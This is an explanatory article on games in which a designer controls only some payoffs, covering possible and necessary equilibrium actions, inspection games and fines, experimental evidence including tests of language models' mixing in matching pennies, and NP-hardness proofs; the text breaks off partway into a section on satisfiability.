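# Games in which a designer sets only some of the payoffs

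## What does it mean to control only some of a game's payoffs?

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several parties each choose an action, and each party's gain, or payoff, depends on everyone's choices. Most of the theory takes the payoffs as given and studies how the players will act. But an outside party can often change a few of the payoffs. A city can charge drivers to enter its centre, but it cannot control how much they value the trip. A wildlife agency can set a higher fine for poaching in the core of a reserve than at its edge, but it cannot set the price the poacher gets for the catch.

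That party, the designer, moves first and changes whatever payoffs it can. The players then play the resulting game, responding to both the changed and the unchanged payoffs. Research on such games asks which outcomes a designer can bring about, what they cost, and how hard it is to find the right change. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (Brill, Freeman and Conitzer, 2016) gives one precise model, called the incompletely specified game.

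### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff matrix is a table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which first appeared in 2004, uses a small payoff matrix to describe congestion. Two agents each pick one of two service providers, such as a fast and a slow communication line. An agent alone on a line gets 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. If both pick the same line, its speed halves and so do their payoffs. In each cell below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

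| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. If agent 1 takes the fast line and agent 2 the slow one, agent 1's payoff would fall from 6 to 2 by switching and agent 2's from 4 to 3, so this is an equilibrium. Swapping the agents' places gives another. The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If each agent takes the fast line with probability 4/5, the other expects 3.6 from either line, so neither can gain by switching. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

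A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. The congestion game has no dominated strategies, since each line is the better choice when the other agent is on the other line. Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies. This is a much weaker assumption than equilibrium, because players can avoid dominated strategies without guessing what the others will do, whereas an equilibrium, particularly when there are several, holds only if everybody expects it.

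Brill and his co-authors work with zero-sum games, two-player games in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Each cell therefore needs only one number, the row player's payoff, which the row player wants to be large and the column player wants to be small. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but the row player gets the same amount in all of them, and this amount is called the value of the game.

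### Open entries and completions

In an incompletely specified game, some cells of the matrix hold a set of allowed values instead of a single number. The designer picks one value from each set, and the ordinary game that results is a completion. Brill, in *Computing the Optimal Game*, the slides of a talk on the joint work, gives an example with a single open cell:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 2 |
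| **B** | {0, 2} | 3 |

The row player chooses T or B, the column player chooses L or R, and the designer decides whether the cell at B and L holds 0 or 2. Against T, the column player loses 1 with L and 2 with R. Against B, the column player loses 0 or 2 with L and 3 with R. So R is a dominated strategy whatever the designer does. The row player can work that out and needs to look only at the L column. If the designer writes 0, the row player gets 1 from T and 0 from B, so the row player chooses T and the value of the game is 1. If the designer writes 2, the row player switches to B and the value rises to 2.

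The designer in this game can determine which row the row player picks but cannot get the column player to pick R. An action is a possible equilibrium action if at least one completion has an equilibrium in which a player uses it with positive probability. It is a necessary equilibrium action if every completion has such an equilibrium. T and B are both possible, but neither is necessary, because for each of them there is a completion in which no equilibrium uses it. L is necessary, and R is not possible.

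Voting theory has a pair of concepts closely related to this one. When some voters' preferences are missing, a candidate is a possible winner if some way of filling them in makes that candidate win, and a necessary winner if every way does. In *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, Lang applies the same distinction between some completions and all completions to efficiency and fair division.

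With one open cell and two possible values, anyone can check both completions by hand. Thirty such cells allow more than a billion completions, and Brill and his co-authors proved that choosing the best one is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of such problems would yield a fast method for all of them, but whether any exists was still an open question in December 2026.

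### Between a fixed game and a free hand

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em poker, the rules are fixed and the only task is to play well. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with writing rules for auctions, votes and the like, is at the opposite extreme. The designer is typically free to choose the whole game, and the difficulty is that the players know things the designer does not, above all their own preferences.

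Brill, Freeman and Conitzer (2021) place most real cases somewhere between these extremes. For example, planners who protect roads or flights against attack have to work with their existing guards and targets from day to day. In the long run they can add guards or reorganise the targets, which changes the game without replacing it. Similarly, a large search engine that sells advertising space by auction would find an entirely new design difficult and costly to introduce, because its advertisers are used to the existing auction and have software that connects to it. The company can still adjust parts of the auction in its own favour.

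Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)*, call this kind of work equilibrium design, in which the designer modifies the incentives in a given game and cannot create a game from scratch. Their example is London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, where an authority may be unable to enforce a rule of conduct but can still charge people for breaking it.

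In an incompletely specified game, the designer fills in the missing payoffs before the players choose. By then, every cell holds one number and both players know it. Despite the similar name, a game of incomplete information is one in which the players themselves lack knowledge, typically about one another's payoffs, as when a bidder does not know how much a rival would pay.

The same mathematics applies when there is no designer and an analyst does not know some of the payoffs, because they are expensive to measure or vary with conditions such as the weather. A possible equilibrium action is then one that the analyst cannot yet rule out, and a necessary one is an action that will belong to some equilibrium whatever the missing payoffs turn out to be. The analyst can use both concepts without assigning probabilities to the values the missing payoffs might take.

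### The ways in which control can be partial

One way to limit a designer is to list the values allowed in certain cells. Other researchers use different limits, and what the designer can do depends on which limits they use.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, let the designer rewrite every payoff, but only with values from one fixed finite set, just as a manager grading staff might have only the letters A, B, C, D and F. To make one cell of a zero-sum game a strict equilibrium, where either player would lose by switching alone, the designer has to make its number larger than the others in its column and smaller than the others in its row. That takes at least three different values, and three are enough for any cell. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) treats a less restricted case, in which the designer sets a continuous parameter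 that affects the payoffs rather than filling in each cell separately.

In *Designing the Game to Play* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2018), the designer is a defender who can change what an attacker gains from a successful attack on each target, or loses by getting caught there. The defender's own payoffs stay the same. Larger changes cost more, and the paper studies three separate budget limits: on the total amount of change, on the number of targets altered, and on the change at any one target.

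In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the designer can only make binding promises to pay a player a stated sum if a stated combination of actions occurs. The designer can therefore raise payoffs but cannot lower them with fines, forbid actions or change the rules. Najib and Perelli also let the designer only add to payoffs. Their game continues forever, moving through a series of states, and the designer can base rewards on the current state and the history that led to it. Rewards at each step are capped, and the designer's spending is subtracted from the designer's own payoff.

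| What is limited | Tighter control | Looser control |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries are open | A few listed cells, or only one player's payoffs | Every cell, for every player |
| Which values are allowed | A small finite set, such as {0, 2} | Any number in a range |
| Direction of change | Upwards only, by adding rewards | Up or down |
| What payments may depend on | The current state only | The full combination of actions, or the history of play |
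| Budget | A cap on total change, on the number of changes, on each change, or on payments at each step | No cap |

The limits can occur in any combination. A designer may be allowed to change every payoff but have almost no money, or have plenty of money but see too little of the players' behaviour to know when to pay.

### Which equilibrium will the players reach?

Filling the open cells fully specifies the game but may not determine its outcome. The congestion game has three equilibria. In two of them, the agents use different lines and receive a total of 10. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, they sometimes collide, and their expected total is 7.2. A designer who cares about that total cannot evaluate the game without a view on which equilibrium the agents will reach.

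An optimistic designer judges a game by the equilibrium that is best for the designer, and a pessimistic designer judges it by the worst. Najib and Perelli define a separate problem for each. Rewards achieve a weak improvement if they raise the designer's payoff in the best equilibrium by more than a set amount, and a strong improvement if they do so in the worst. In one of their examples, a robot moves between locations, and the designer wants it to carry goods along a particular corridor. The robot gains nothing from any route, so every route is an equilibrium, including one in which it shuttles forever into an area under maintenance and the designer gets nothing.

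The distinction remains even in zero-sum games, where each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, because the designer may care which actions the players use. Brill and colleagues give an example in which both players choose from the same four actions, a, b, c and d. If one player's action beats the other's, the loser pays the winner 1; if the two actions tie, nobody pays. Action a beats b, b beats c, and c beats d. The designer decides how a fares against d, and every other pairing is a tie.

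The designer can complete the game in three ways, by letting a beat d, tie with it or lose to it, and the choice applies to both players alike. The designer wants the players to use only a and c. If a beats d or ties with it, every equilibrium strategy puts all its weight on a and c, with at least half on a. If a loses to d, an equal mix of a and c is still an equilibrium strategy, but so is an equal mix of b and d, or of all four. The value is 0 in all three completions, so the players have no reason to prefer one. A designer who is optimistic about which equilibrium the players will choose finds the three equally good, but a pessimistic designer will not let a lose to d.

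This also explains why possible and necessary equilibrium actions are the right things to look for. An optimistic designer who gets 1 whenever a player uses a certain action, and 0 otherwise, can get more than 0 exactly when the action is possible. A pessimistic designer who loses 1 whenever the player uses the action can avoid any loss exactly when the action is not necessary. In the four-action game, b is possible but not necessary, so an optimistic designer who wants b can hope for it, and a pessimistic designer who fears b can prevent it.

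Whether optimism is reasonable depends on the setting. It is defensible when the designer can talk to the players, because the designer can recommend an equilibrium and no player gains by departing from it alone. An attacker will not take recommendations from a defender. Even so, Shi and colleagues follow an optimistic convention common in work on security and assume that an attacker who is indifferent between several targets picks the one that is best for the defender. The usual justification is that the defender could make the attacker strictly prefer that target by changing the guarding very slightly.

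Some researchers avoid choosing between the best and worst equilibrium. Han and colleagues require the new game to have exactly one equilibrium, so the designer knows what the players will do if they play an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz do not assume equilibrium play. They count a promise as successful only if every combination of undominated strategies leads to an outcome the designer wants.

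## How do players respond when one payoff is changed?

In a small zero-sum game from Brill and colleagues, a designer can get a player to stop using an action by lowering the payoff of the alternative, but not by raising it. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, as before.

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | −2 | 1 |
| **b** | {−1, 1} | 0 |

The designer wants the row player never to choose t, and can write either 1 or −1 in the open cell. If the designer writes 1, no pair of actions is stable. When the row player chooses b, the column player moves to r, where b earns nothing. The row player then switches to t, which earns 1 against r. The column player goes back to ℓ, where t loses 2, and the row player returns to b.

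The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, and each player will mix two actions only if both give the same expected payoff. Let p be the probability that the row player chooses t. The column player's expected loss is −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p from ℓ and p from r, and these are equal when p = 1/4. Let q be the probability that the column player chooses ℓ. The row player's expected payoff is −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q from t and q from b, so q is also 1/4, and the value of the game is 1/4.

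If the designer sets the payoff to −1 instead, ℓ is better for the column player against both rows, so the column player always chooses ℓ. The row player then loses 2 by choosing t and 1 by choosing b, and so always chooses b. The designer has stopped the row player from choosing t, but has also lowered the value of the game to the row player from 1/4 to −1.

The effect is stronger if the designer may set larger payoffs. With any positive number x in the open cell, the same equations give t a probability of x/(3 + x), so at x = 9 the row player chooses t three times out of four. This happens because a high payoff for b against ℓ makes ℓ worse for the column player, who then plays it only one time in twelve, and the row player does better with t against r.

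In the four-action game of Brill and colleagues, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats d, the players can use b and d only if the designer lets a lose to d. The game's value is 0, so a mixed strategy is part of an equilibrium exactly when its expected payoff is at least 0 against each of the four actions. The conditions for b and c don't depend on the payoff between a and d, which the designer sets. Against b, a wins and c loses, so the strategy must play a at least as often as c. Against c, b wins and d loses, so it must play b at least as often as d.

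The other two conditions depend on how the designer sets the payoff between a and d. Playing b against a loses. If a also beats d, the player can use neither b nor d. If a and d tie, nothing offsets the losses from b, so the player cannot use b, and cannot use d either because d cannot be likelier than b. If d beats a, the wins from d can offset the losses from b, provided that d is at least as likely as b. Since d also cannot be likelier than b, the two must be equally likely. By the same reasoning, the condition against d makes a and c equally likely.

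The designer's choice therefore decides whether the players can use b, although none of b's own payoffs depends on it.

### Why the opponent's payoffs set the mix

In a zero-sum game, changing one player's payoff also changes the other's, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes altered a player's behavior. The two effects can be separated when each player has separate payoffs. In a game with two rows, two columns and no equilibrium in which both players choose an action for certain, the column player is willing to mix only if the left and right columns have the same expected payoff. That equation contains the column player's payoffs and the probability that the row player chooses the top row, but not the row player's payoffs. So each player's payoffs determine the other player's equilibrium probabilities.

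Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect. It applies only while the players keep mixing the same actions. A change that makes one action best whatever the opponent does, like the −1 in the first example, can completely alter the player's own behaviour.

### Fines and inspections

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, applied the argument to law enforcement. Police react to drivers, preferring to patrol when people speed and to save the effort when they do not. Many economists had treated a speeding driver's chance of meeting the police as given, like the chance of rain, which does not depend on whether people carry umbrellas. They concluded that higher fines mean less speeding. Tsebelis calls treating a responsive opponent as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

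*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) includes a simple version of the game. The offender gains g from an offence but pays a fine f, larger than g, if inspected. An inspection costs the inspector k, and catching an offender earns the inspector a reward r, larger than k. The offender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
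|---|---|---|
| **Offend** | g − f, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Comply** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

A potential offender is indifferent between offending and not offending when the chance of an inspection is g/f, and the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of an offence is k/r. Suppose g and k are both 5 and r is 10. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects 83% of the time if the fine is 6 and 20% of the time if it is 25. The rate of offending is 50% in both cases, because k/r does not include the fine.

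Tsebelis describes how a higher fine could discourage offences only at first. The police would notice that they were catching fewer people and cut back their patrols, and people would start to offend again. Paying people to obey the law has the same result in his model. The police inspect less, and offending returns to its old level.

A designer who controls only the fine can therefore reduce inspections but not offending. Tsebelis argues that to reduce offending, the designer should change the inspectors' payoffs. In the example, raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 20 halves the equilibrium rate of offending from 50% to 25% and leaves the inspection rate unchanged. Similarly, he argues that managers who can set both rewards and penalties for their staff have a reason to make them large, because they can then monitor less, but the staff will break the rules as often as before.

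### Does the result survive outside the model?

The conclusion holds only if the fine exceeds the gain from the offence, since otherwise people offend whether or not anyone inspects. The inspector must also gain from inspecting when people offend, lose from inspecting when they do not, and be free to adjust the inspection rate. If a fixed budget or a fixed number of cameras sets that rate, a higher fine deters offences in the ordinary way.

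Tsebelis shows that the same rates can arise without great cleverness on either side, if drivers and police merely compare the payoffs each choice has produced and move towards the better one. The rates also arise approximately if players know only their own payoffs and everyone else's vary slightly at random. He extends the claim to games with many kinds of crime, but there he relies on a supposed theorem that any two-player game with no pure-strategy equilibrium has exactly one mixed equilibrium. This is false because a player in a matching game who has two identical copies of "heads" can split the probability of playing heads between them in any proportion, and every split gives another equilibrium. The indifference argument still holds for each set of actions in use, but it does not determine which equilibrium the players will move to.

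Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*, debated whether a game between two players who meet once is an adequate model. Bianco wanted a repeated game. As Rauhut and Junker explain his argument, a person and an inspector who meet repeatedly can reach an understanding in which the person does not offend and the inspector does not inspect. Both are better off, since the inspector saves the cost of inspecting and the person avoids the fine. A higher fine makes this understanding easier to sustain, so it can reduce crime after all. Tsebelis replied that such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police officers and few inhabitants. His reply seems right for speeding, but weaker for a tax office that audits the same large companies every year.

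A more serious difficulty is that some inspectors can commit in advance. Tsebelis considered a police force that moves first and concluded that nothing changes, because if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, people stop offending and the police then want to cut back. But police who are bound to a schedule cannot cut back. Suppose that each offence also harms the inspector, whether or not it is detected. This harm does not affect the choice between inspecting and not inspecting, so without commitment half of the people still offend. With a fine of 25, an inspector who commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time stops all offences. This costs about 1 per period, which is worthwhile if an offence does more than 2 in harm. With a fine of 6, the inspector has to inspect more than 83% of the time, which costs about 4.2 and is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about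 8.3. If the harm is between 2 and about 8.3, raising the fine from 6 to 25 therefore reduces the share of people who offend from one half to zero.

Members of the public also differ in how tempted they are to offend, but this alone does not restore the deterrent effect of a higher fine. If all inspectors have the same costs and rewards, they are indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting at only one overall rate of offending, whoever the offenders are. A higher fine does reduce offending when inspectors differ, so that some find an inspection worthwhile at a lower rate of offending than others do. As offending falls, the least eager inspectors stop inspecting first and the rest continue, so the rate of inspection falls too. Tsebelis's result is the limiting case in which the differences among inspectors become very small.

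Evidence from actual crime does not settle whether penalties deter it. Tsebelis pointed to a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that they do. But failing to confirm an effect is weak support for a theory that predicts no effect, especially since legislators may raise penalties because crime is rising. Rauhut and Junker list later field studies that found a deterrent effect and others that did not. In a laboratory, an experimenter can change one payoff and keep everything else the same.

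### What people do when one payoff changes

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a series of games once each. For each game, they found payoffs at which people behaved much as equilibrium theory predicts, then changed the payoffs until the prediction failed. One game was matching pennies, in which the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the column player wants to avoid a match. Whoever succeeds gets 80, and the other gets 40.

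Goeree and Holt then changed only the row player's prize for matching on Top and Left. Since the column player's payoffs stayed the same, the row player's equilibrium probability of choosing Top stayed at one half.

| Row player's prize for Top and Left | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
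| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The row players chose almost entirely according to their own prize, which should not affect their choices in equilibrium. The column players came fairly close to their predicted rates, but their small departure was enough to give the row players a good reason to choose Top. In the game with the large prize, when 16% of column players choose Left, Top earns an average of 85 and Bottom earns 74. At the equilibrium rate of 12.5%, each would earn 75.

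Rauhut and Junker tested the inspection game on 196 people in Leipzig, and *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) also analyses the experiment. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief faced an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and received 10 for detecting a theft. The experimenters drew new groups of four in each of the 30 rounds so that no pair could build up the kind of understanding Bianco describes. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 for the other 15, rising in one version of the experiment and falling in the other.

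The observed figures below are the ranges that cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Observed, fine rising | Observed, fine falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft, fine of 6** | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| **Theft, fine of 25** | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| **Inspection, fine of 6** | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| **Inspection, fine of 25** | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the fine for theft was higher, as the theory predicts, even though they neither paid nor received the fine. However, they cut back much less than predicted. People also stole less, although the theory predicts no change in theft. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical estimates, the fine affected theft more strongly than inspection. Because inspectors did not cut back far enough under the high fine, people could expect to lose by stealing, so they stole less.

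The experiment supports Tsebelis's claim that fines affect how inspectors behave, but not his claim that this is their only effect. Thirty rounds may also be too few for the players' behaviour to stabilise. Rauhut compared the decisions with a model in which players respond to their opponents' average behaviour so far, and found that people learn slowly in this game.

The theory also treats a reward for compliance and a fine for an offence as interchangeable, but laboratory games between employers and workers suggest that they are not. When employers could reward or punish workers whether or not they had inspected them, rewards were more effective than punishments.

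### Mistakes that depend on their cost

In an ordinary equilibrium, players never choose an action that pays even slightly less than another. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, drops this requirement. Players sometimes make mistakes, but they make fewer of them the more those mistakes cost, and each player takes the other's mistakes into account. In the most common version, the probability of choosing Top is

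1 / (1 + e^(−λD)),

where D is the expected payoff of Top minus that of Bottom, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to the difference. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player approaches a perfect response. A similar equation gives the column player's probability of choosing Left, and a quantal response equilibrium is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations at once.

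A player's own payoffs now affect that player's choices. Suppose that the row player in matching pennies chooses Top half of the time and the prize for Top and Left rises. This raises D, so the row player chooses Top more often. The column player responds by choosing Left less often, which lowers D, but not all the way to 0. If D fell to 0, the row player would return to choosing Top half of the time, and the column player would have no reason to avoid Left. The model therefore predicts that both players respond to the change, as they did in both experiments.

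The model predicts the size of the response less well. If both players have the same λ and care only about their expected earnings, no value of λ makes the row player choose Top more than about 85% of the time when the prize is 320, or less than about 35% of the time when it is 44. Goeree and Holt observed 96% and 8%. The model assumes that each player correctly anticipates how often the other will choose each action, but people who play a game once have had no chance to learn this. A row player who guesses that Left and Right are equally likely expects 180 from Top and 60 from Bottom when the prize is 320, and 42 from Top and 60 from Bottom when it is 44. That guess would explain the row players' choices better than an equilibrium does. It would not explain the column players' choices, because a column player who made the same guess about Top and Bottom would be indifferent between Left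 and Right. The column players evidently foresaw that the large prize would lead their opponents to choose Top.

The model comes closer to the results of the theft experiment, in which players had 30 rounds to learn about one another. With λ at 0.1 per point, it gives a theft rate of 55% and an inspection rate of 51% under the low fine, and 34% and 46% under the high one. The fall in theft is about as large as the one Rauhut and Junker observed, but the fall in inspections is too small. Both falls are larger at higher values of λ.

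Rauhut and Junker arrived at a similar explanation by simulation. Their simulated players tracked how often they had met inspections or thefts, calculated which action had the higher payoff, and then added random noise to the comparison, so that large differences in payoff still usually determined the choice. The average rates matched Tsebelis's prediction when there was no noise, and matched the human data when noise made up about half of the decision. A rival model, which added the noise to the players' beliefs about their opponents, did not fit the data at any noise level. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not perfectly rational. They chose the amount of noise after seeing the results, so the match shows that such an explanation can work but does not test it on new data.

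For a designer, then, the size of players' errors matters as well as their payoffs. A fine that has no effect on perfectly rational offenders can have a considerable effect on real ones, and a designer who uses the fine to save money on inspections will save less than the equilibrium formula predicts.

### Language models as players

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game to six language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the open-weight models Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5. The base prize was $10, $100 or $1,000, and the row player's prize for Top and Left was 2, 4 or 8 times that amount. No money changed hands. Each model played both roles and made each decision in a new conversation. Foster used twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters that named the actions and the order in which they were listed,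 to separate reactions to the payoffs from reactions to the wording.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, all six responded to their own prize. With the largest prize, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for Goeree and Holt's human players and 50% in equilibrium. As column players, most models chose Left less often when the row player's prize rose from 2 to 4 times the base, as equilibrium requires, but four of the six barely changed when it rose again to 8 times. GPT-6 Luna came closer, choosing Left 33.6% of the time at 4 times the base and 23.1% at 8 times, where equilibrium requires 25% and 12.5%. Nemotron chose Left about 47% of the time at both prizes because, as column player, it nearly always picked the action the prompt listed first.

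An average near one half did not mean that a model was mixing. With the smallest prize, where the two actions look equally good to the row player, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Top and Bottom came out even only because Foster had listed each first equally often. With the larger prizes, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to most versions of the prompt. The similarity to the human figure of 96% is therefore partly misleading, because Goeree and Holt's figure describes a group of people who each chose once, while many of Foster's describe one model repeating the same answer. Multiplying all the prizes by ten, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged, moved no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points.

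A model can miss the equilibrium because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it cannot carry out the right ones. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) documents the second problem. Models asked to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise answered "0" nearly every time. The paper also tested a zero-sum version of matching pennies in which the player who wants to match stands to win or lose $1.50 by choosing Heads and $1.00 by choosing Tails. In equilibrium, that player chooses Heads 40% of the time. The models could work out the correct mix but did not follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 almost always took the more likely action, and three other models departed from the mix in less regular ways.

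Foster separated the two problems by also giving the models a task with no opponent or prizes, in which they chose between two letters with stated probabilities. None of the six could do this reliably unaided, and showing them their earlier choices did not solve the problem. With a tool that supplied random numbers, they came much closer to the stated probabilities. In the game, an opponent could still exploit most of them even when they had the tool, because they had picked the wrong probabilities. An opponent who learns a model's habits from playing one copy could use them against others, so the weakness becomes more valuable to exploit as more people delegate decisions to the same model.

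## How hard is it to choose the open payoffs well?

In a zero-sum game, it is easy to choose the open payoffs that help the row player most. Raising an entry in the matrix never lowers the value of the game, because the row player can keep the same strategy and do at least as well as before. The designer can therefore maximize the value by putting the largest allowed number in every open cell, or minimize it to help the column player by using the smallest. This works for any number of open cells, as long as the designer can set each one independently. If every open cell allows a continuous range, the designer can also give the game any value between the minimum and maximum by raising all the open entries together from their smallest allowed numbers.

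Controlling which actions the players use is much harder. The obvious method of making the desired action's open payoffs as high as possible and every other action's as low as possible can fail. Brill's counterexample adds 2 to every payoff in the earlier game with rows t and b. Lowering b's open payoff makes the row player stop using t, so a designer who wants the row player to use t has to raise b's open payoff instead.

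The designer could instead try every completion. Checking one is fast with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It finds the value of the game and then the highest probability any equilibrium strategy gives to the action in question. But the number of completions doubles with each additional cell that can take two values, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

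### Three kinds of game

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are fast to solve, where "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which a "yes" answer has a proof that is fast to check, even if the proof is slow to find. Whether an action is a possible equilibrium action is a problem in NP, because one suitable completion proves that the answer is yes. Whether an action is necessary is a problem in coNP, the class in which a "no" answer has a proof that is fast to check, because one completion in which no equilibrium uses the action proves that the answer is no.

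Brill and colleagues proved that the possible-action problem is NP-complete and the necessary-action problem is coNP-complete. If P and NP are different classes, as most researchers believe, no method can solve either problem quickly in every case. Both results hold for three kinds of zero-sum game, with a separate proof for each kind.

| Kind of game | What the designer decides | Hard problem used in the proof |
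|---|---|---|
| General zero-sum | The payoff in each open cell, independently | Set cover |
| Symmetric, with payoffs −1, 0 and 1 | Whether one action beats another, ties with it or loses to it | Satisfiability |
| Tournament game | Whether one action beats another or loses to it | Satisfiability, with three conditions per clause |

A proof that the problem is hard for symmetric games does not automatically cover general zero-sum games. Hardness usually carries over from a special case because a method for the general case would also solve the special one. That argument fails here because symmetry also restricts how the designer can fill the open cells. The four-action game of Brill and colleagues has only three completions, because one choice fills both open cells. In a general zero-sum game, the two cells would be independent and there would be nine completions. A method for general games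 might therefore classify an action as possible because of one of the six extra completions, which the designer of a symmetric game cannot use.

Ties cause the same difficulty between the two symmetric kinds of game. A tournament game has no ties between different actions, so a method designed for games with ties might rely on a tie that the designer of a tournament game is not allowed to set.

### Turning a covering problem into a game

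In the set-cover problem, there is a collection of sets and a number k, and the question is whether some k of the sets together contain every element. A city might face it when deciding whether three fire stations are enough to have one near every district. Brill and colleagues illustrate their proof with five elements, k = 3 and four sets, which can be labelled as follows:

- A contains 1 and 2.
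- B contains 3 and 4.
- C contains 3 and 5.
- D contains 2 and 4.

Any cover needs A, the only set containing 1, and C, the only set containing 5. Adding B or D covers the remaining element, 4, so the answer is yes.

The proof converts any set-cover problem into an incompletely specified game so that answering a question about the game also answers the set-cover problem. A fast method for answering that question would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is NP-hard.

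The game in this example has ten rows, ten columns and four open cells. The row player has an "in" row and an "out" row for each set, plus one balancing row and one escape row. The column player has five main columns (one for each set and one for the balancing row) and five element columns. The payoffs below follow from the formulas in the proof.

| | Main columns | Element columns |
|---|---|---|
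| **"In" row of a set** | 0 in the set's own column, 2,000 or −2,000 in the others | 43.5 for each element of the set, 0 for the others |
| **"Out" row of a set** | {−1, 1} in the set's own column, 2,000 or −2,000 in the others | −9.3 for each element of the set, 0 for the others |
| **Balancing row** | −1 in its own column, 2,000 or −2,000 in the others | 0 |
| **Escape row** | A loss of less than 1/125 | A very large gain |

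In the main columns, the payoffs of 2,000 and −2,000 form a version of rock-paper-scissors with five options, each of which beats two others and loses to two. Because these payoffs are so large, a player who favours one option gives the opponent a large advantage. As long as play stays in the main columns, the row player therefore has to give the four sets and the balancing row nearly equal probabilities, between 18.4% and 21.6% each.

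The open cells determine which of a set's two rows the row player uses. In the main columns, the two rows differ only in the set's own column, where the "in" row has a payoff of 0. The "in" row is better if the designer writes −1 in the open cell, and the "out" row is better if the designer writes 1. Filling the four cells therefore means choosing a collection of sets.

The element columns penalise a collection that leaves out an element. Suppose the designer puts in A, B and D. Only C contains element 5, and C's "out" row pays −9.3 in the column for element 5. The row player uses that row about a fifth of the time and gets 0 in that column from the other rows in use, so the column player can gain about 1.9 by moving there. If the designer puts in A, B and C instead, each element column pays 43.5 in at least one row that the row player uses. This outweighs any −9.3 in the same column, so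 the column player stays in the main columns.

The escape row is attractive to the row player as soon as the column player starts using an element column. When the column player stays in the main columns, the escape row gives the row player a slight loss, so the row player avoids it if the rest of the game is worth 0.

The balancing row prevents the designer from simply putting in every set. With three sets in, the row player's payoffs in the rows' own columns are 0 for each of the three, 1 for the set left out and −1 for the balancing row. These add up to 0, so the game without the escape row is worth 0. With all four sets in, they add up to −1, so the row player loses at least 1/125 without the escape row. The row player loses less than that by using the escape row, and so uses it.

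The escape row is therefore a necessary equilibrium action exactly when no three sets cover all the elements. In the example it is not necessary, because the row player avoids it in two of the sixteen completions, the one that includes A, B and C and the one that includes A, C and D. A problem with four sets is easy to solve directly, but the same construction works for thousands of sets.

Brill and colleagues use a variant of this construction to prove that the possible-action problem is hard. They replace the escape row with one that pays 0 in the main columns and gives a very large loss in the element columns. They also reverse the meaning of the open cells, so that writing 1 selects a set, and change the number of balancing rows to match. The row player can use the new row in equilibrium only if the column player stays in the main columns and the other rows are worth no more than 0. Some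 completion meets both conditions exactly when k sets cover all the elements.

In both versions, the designer controls none of the payoffs of the action in question. The open cells affect that action only by changing how the players use other actions, so the obvious method of improving an action's own payoffs is of little help.

### Turning a logical formula into a symmetric game

Choosing the open payoffs well can be hard even without extreme numbers. The set-cover game places payoffs of 2,000 next to payoffs of 1, but the hardness proof for symmetric games needs only −1, 0 and 1. That proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list. A clause might be "v₁ is true, or v₂ is false, or v₃ is true".

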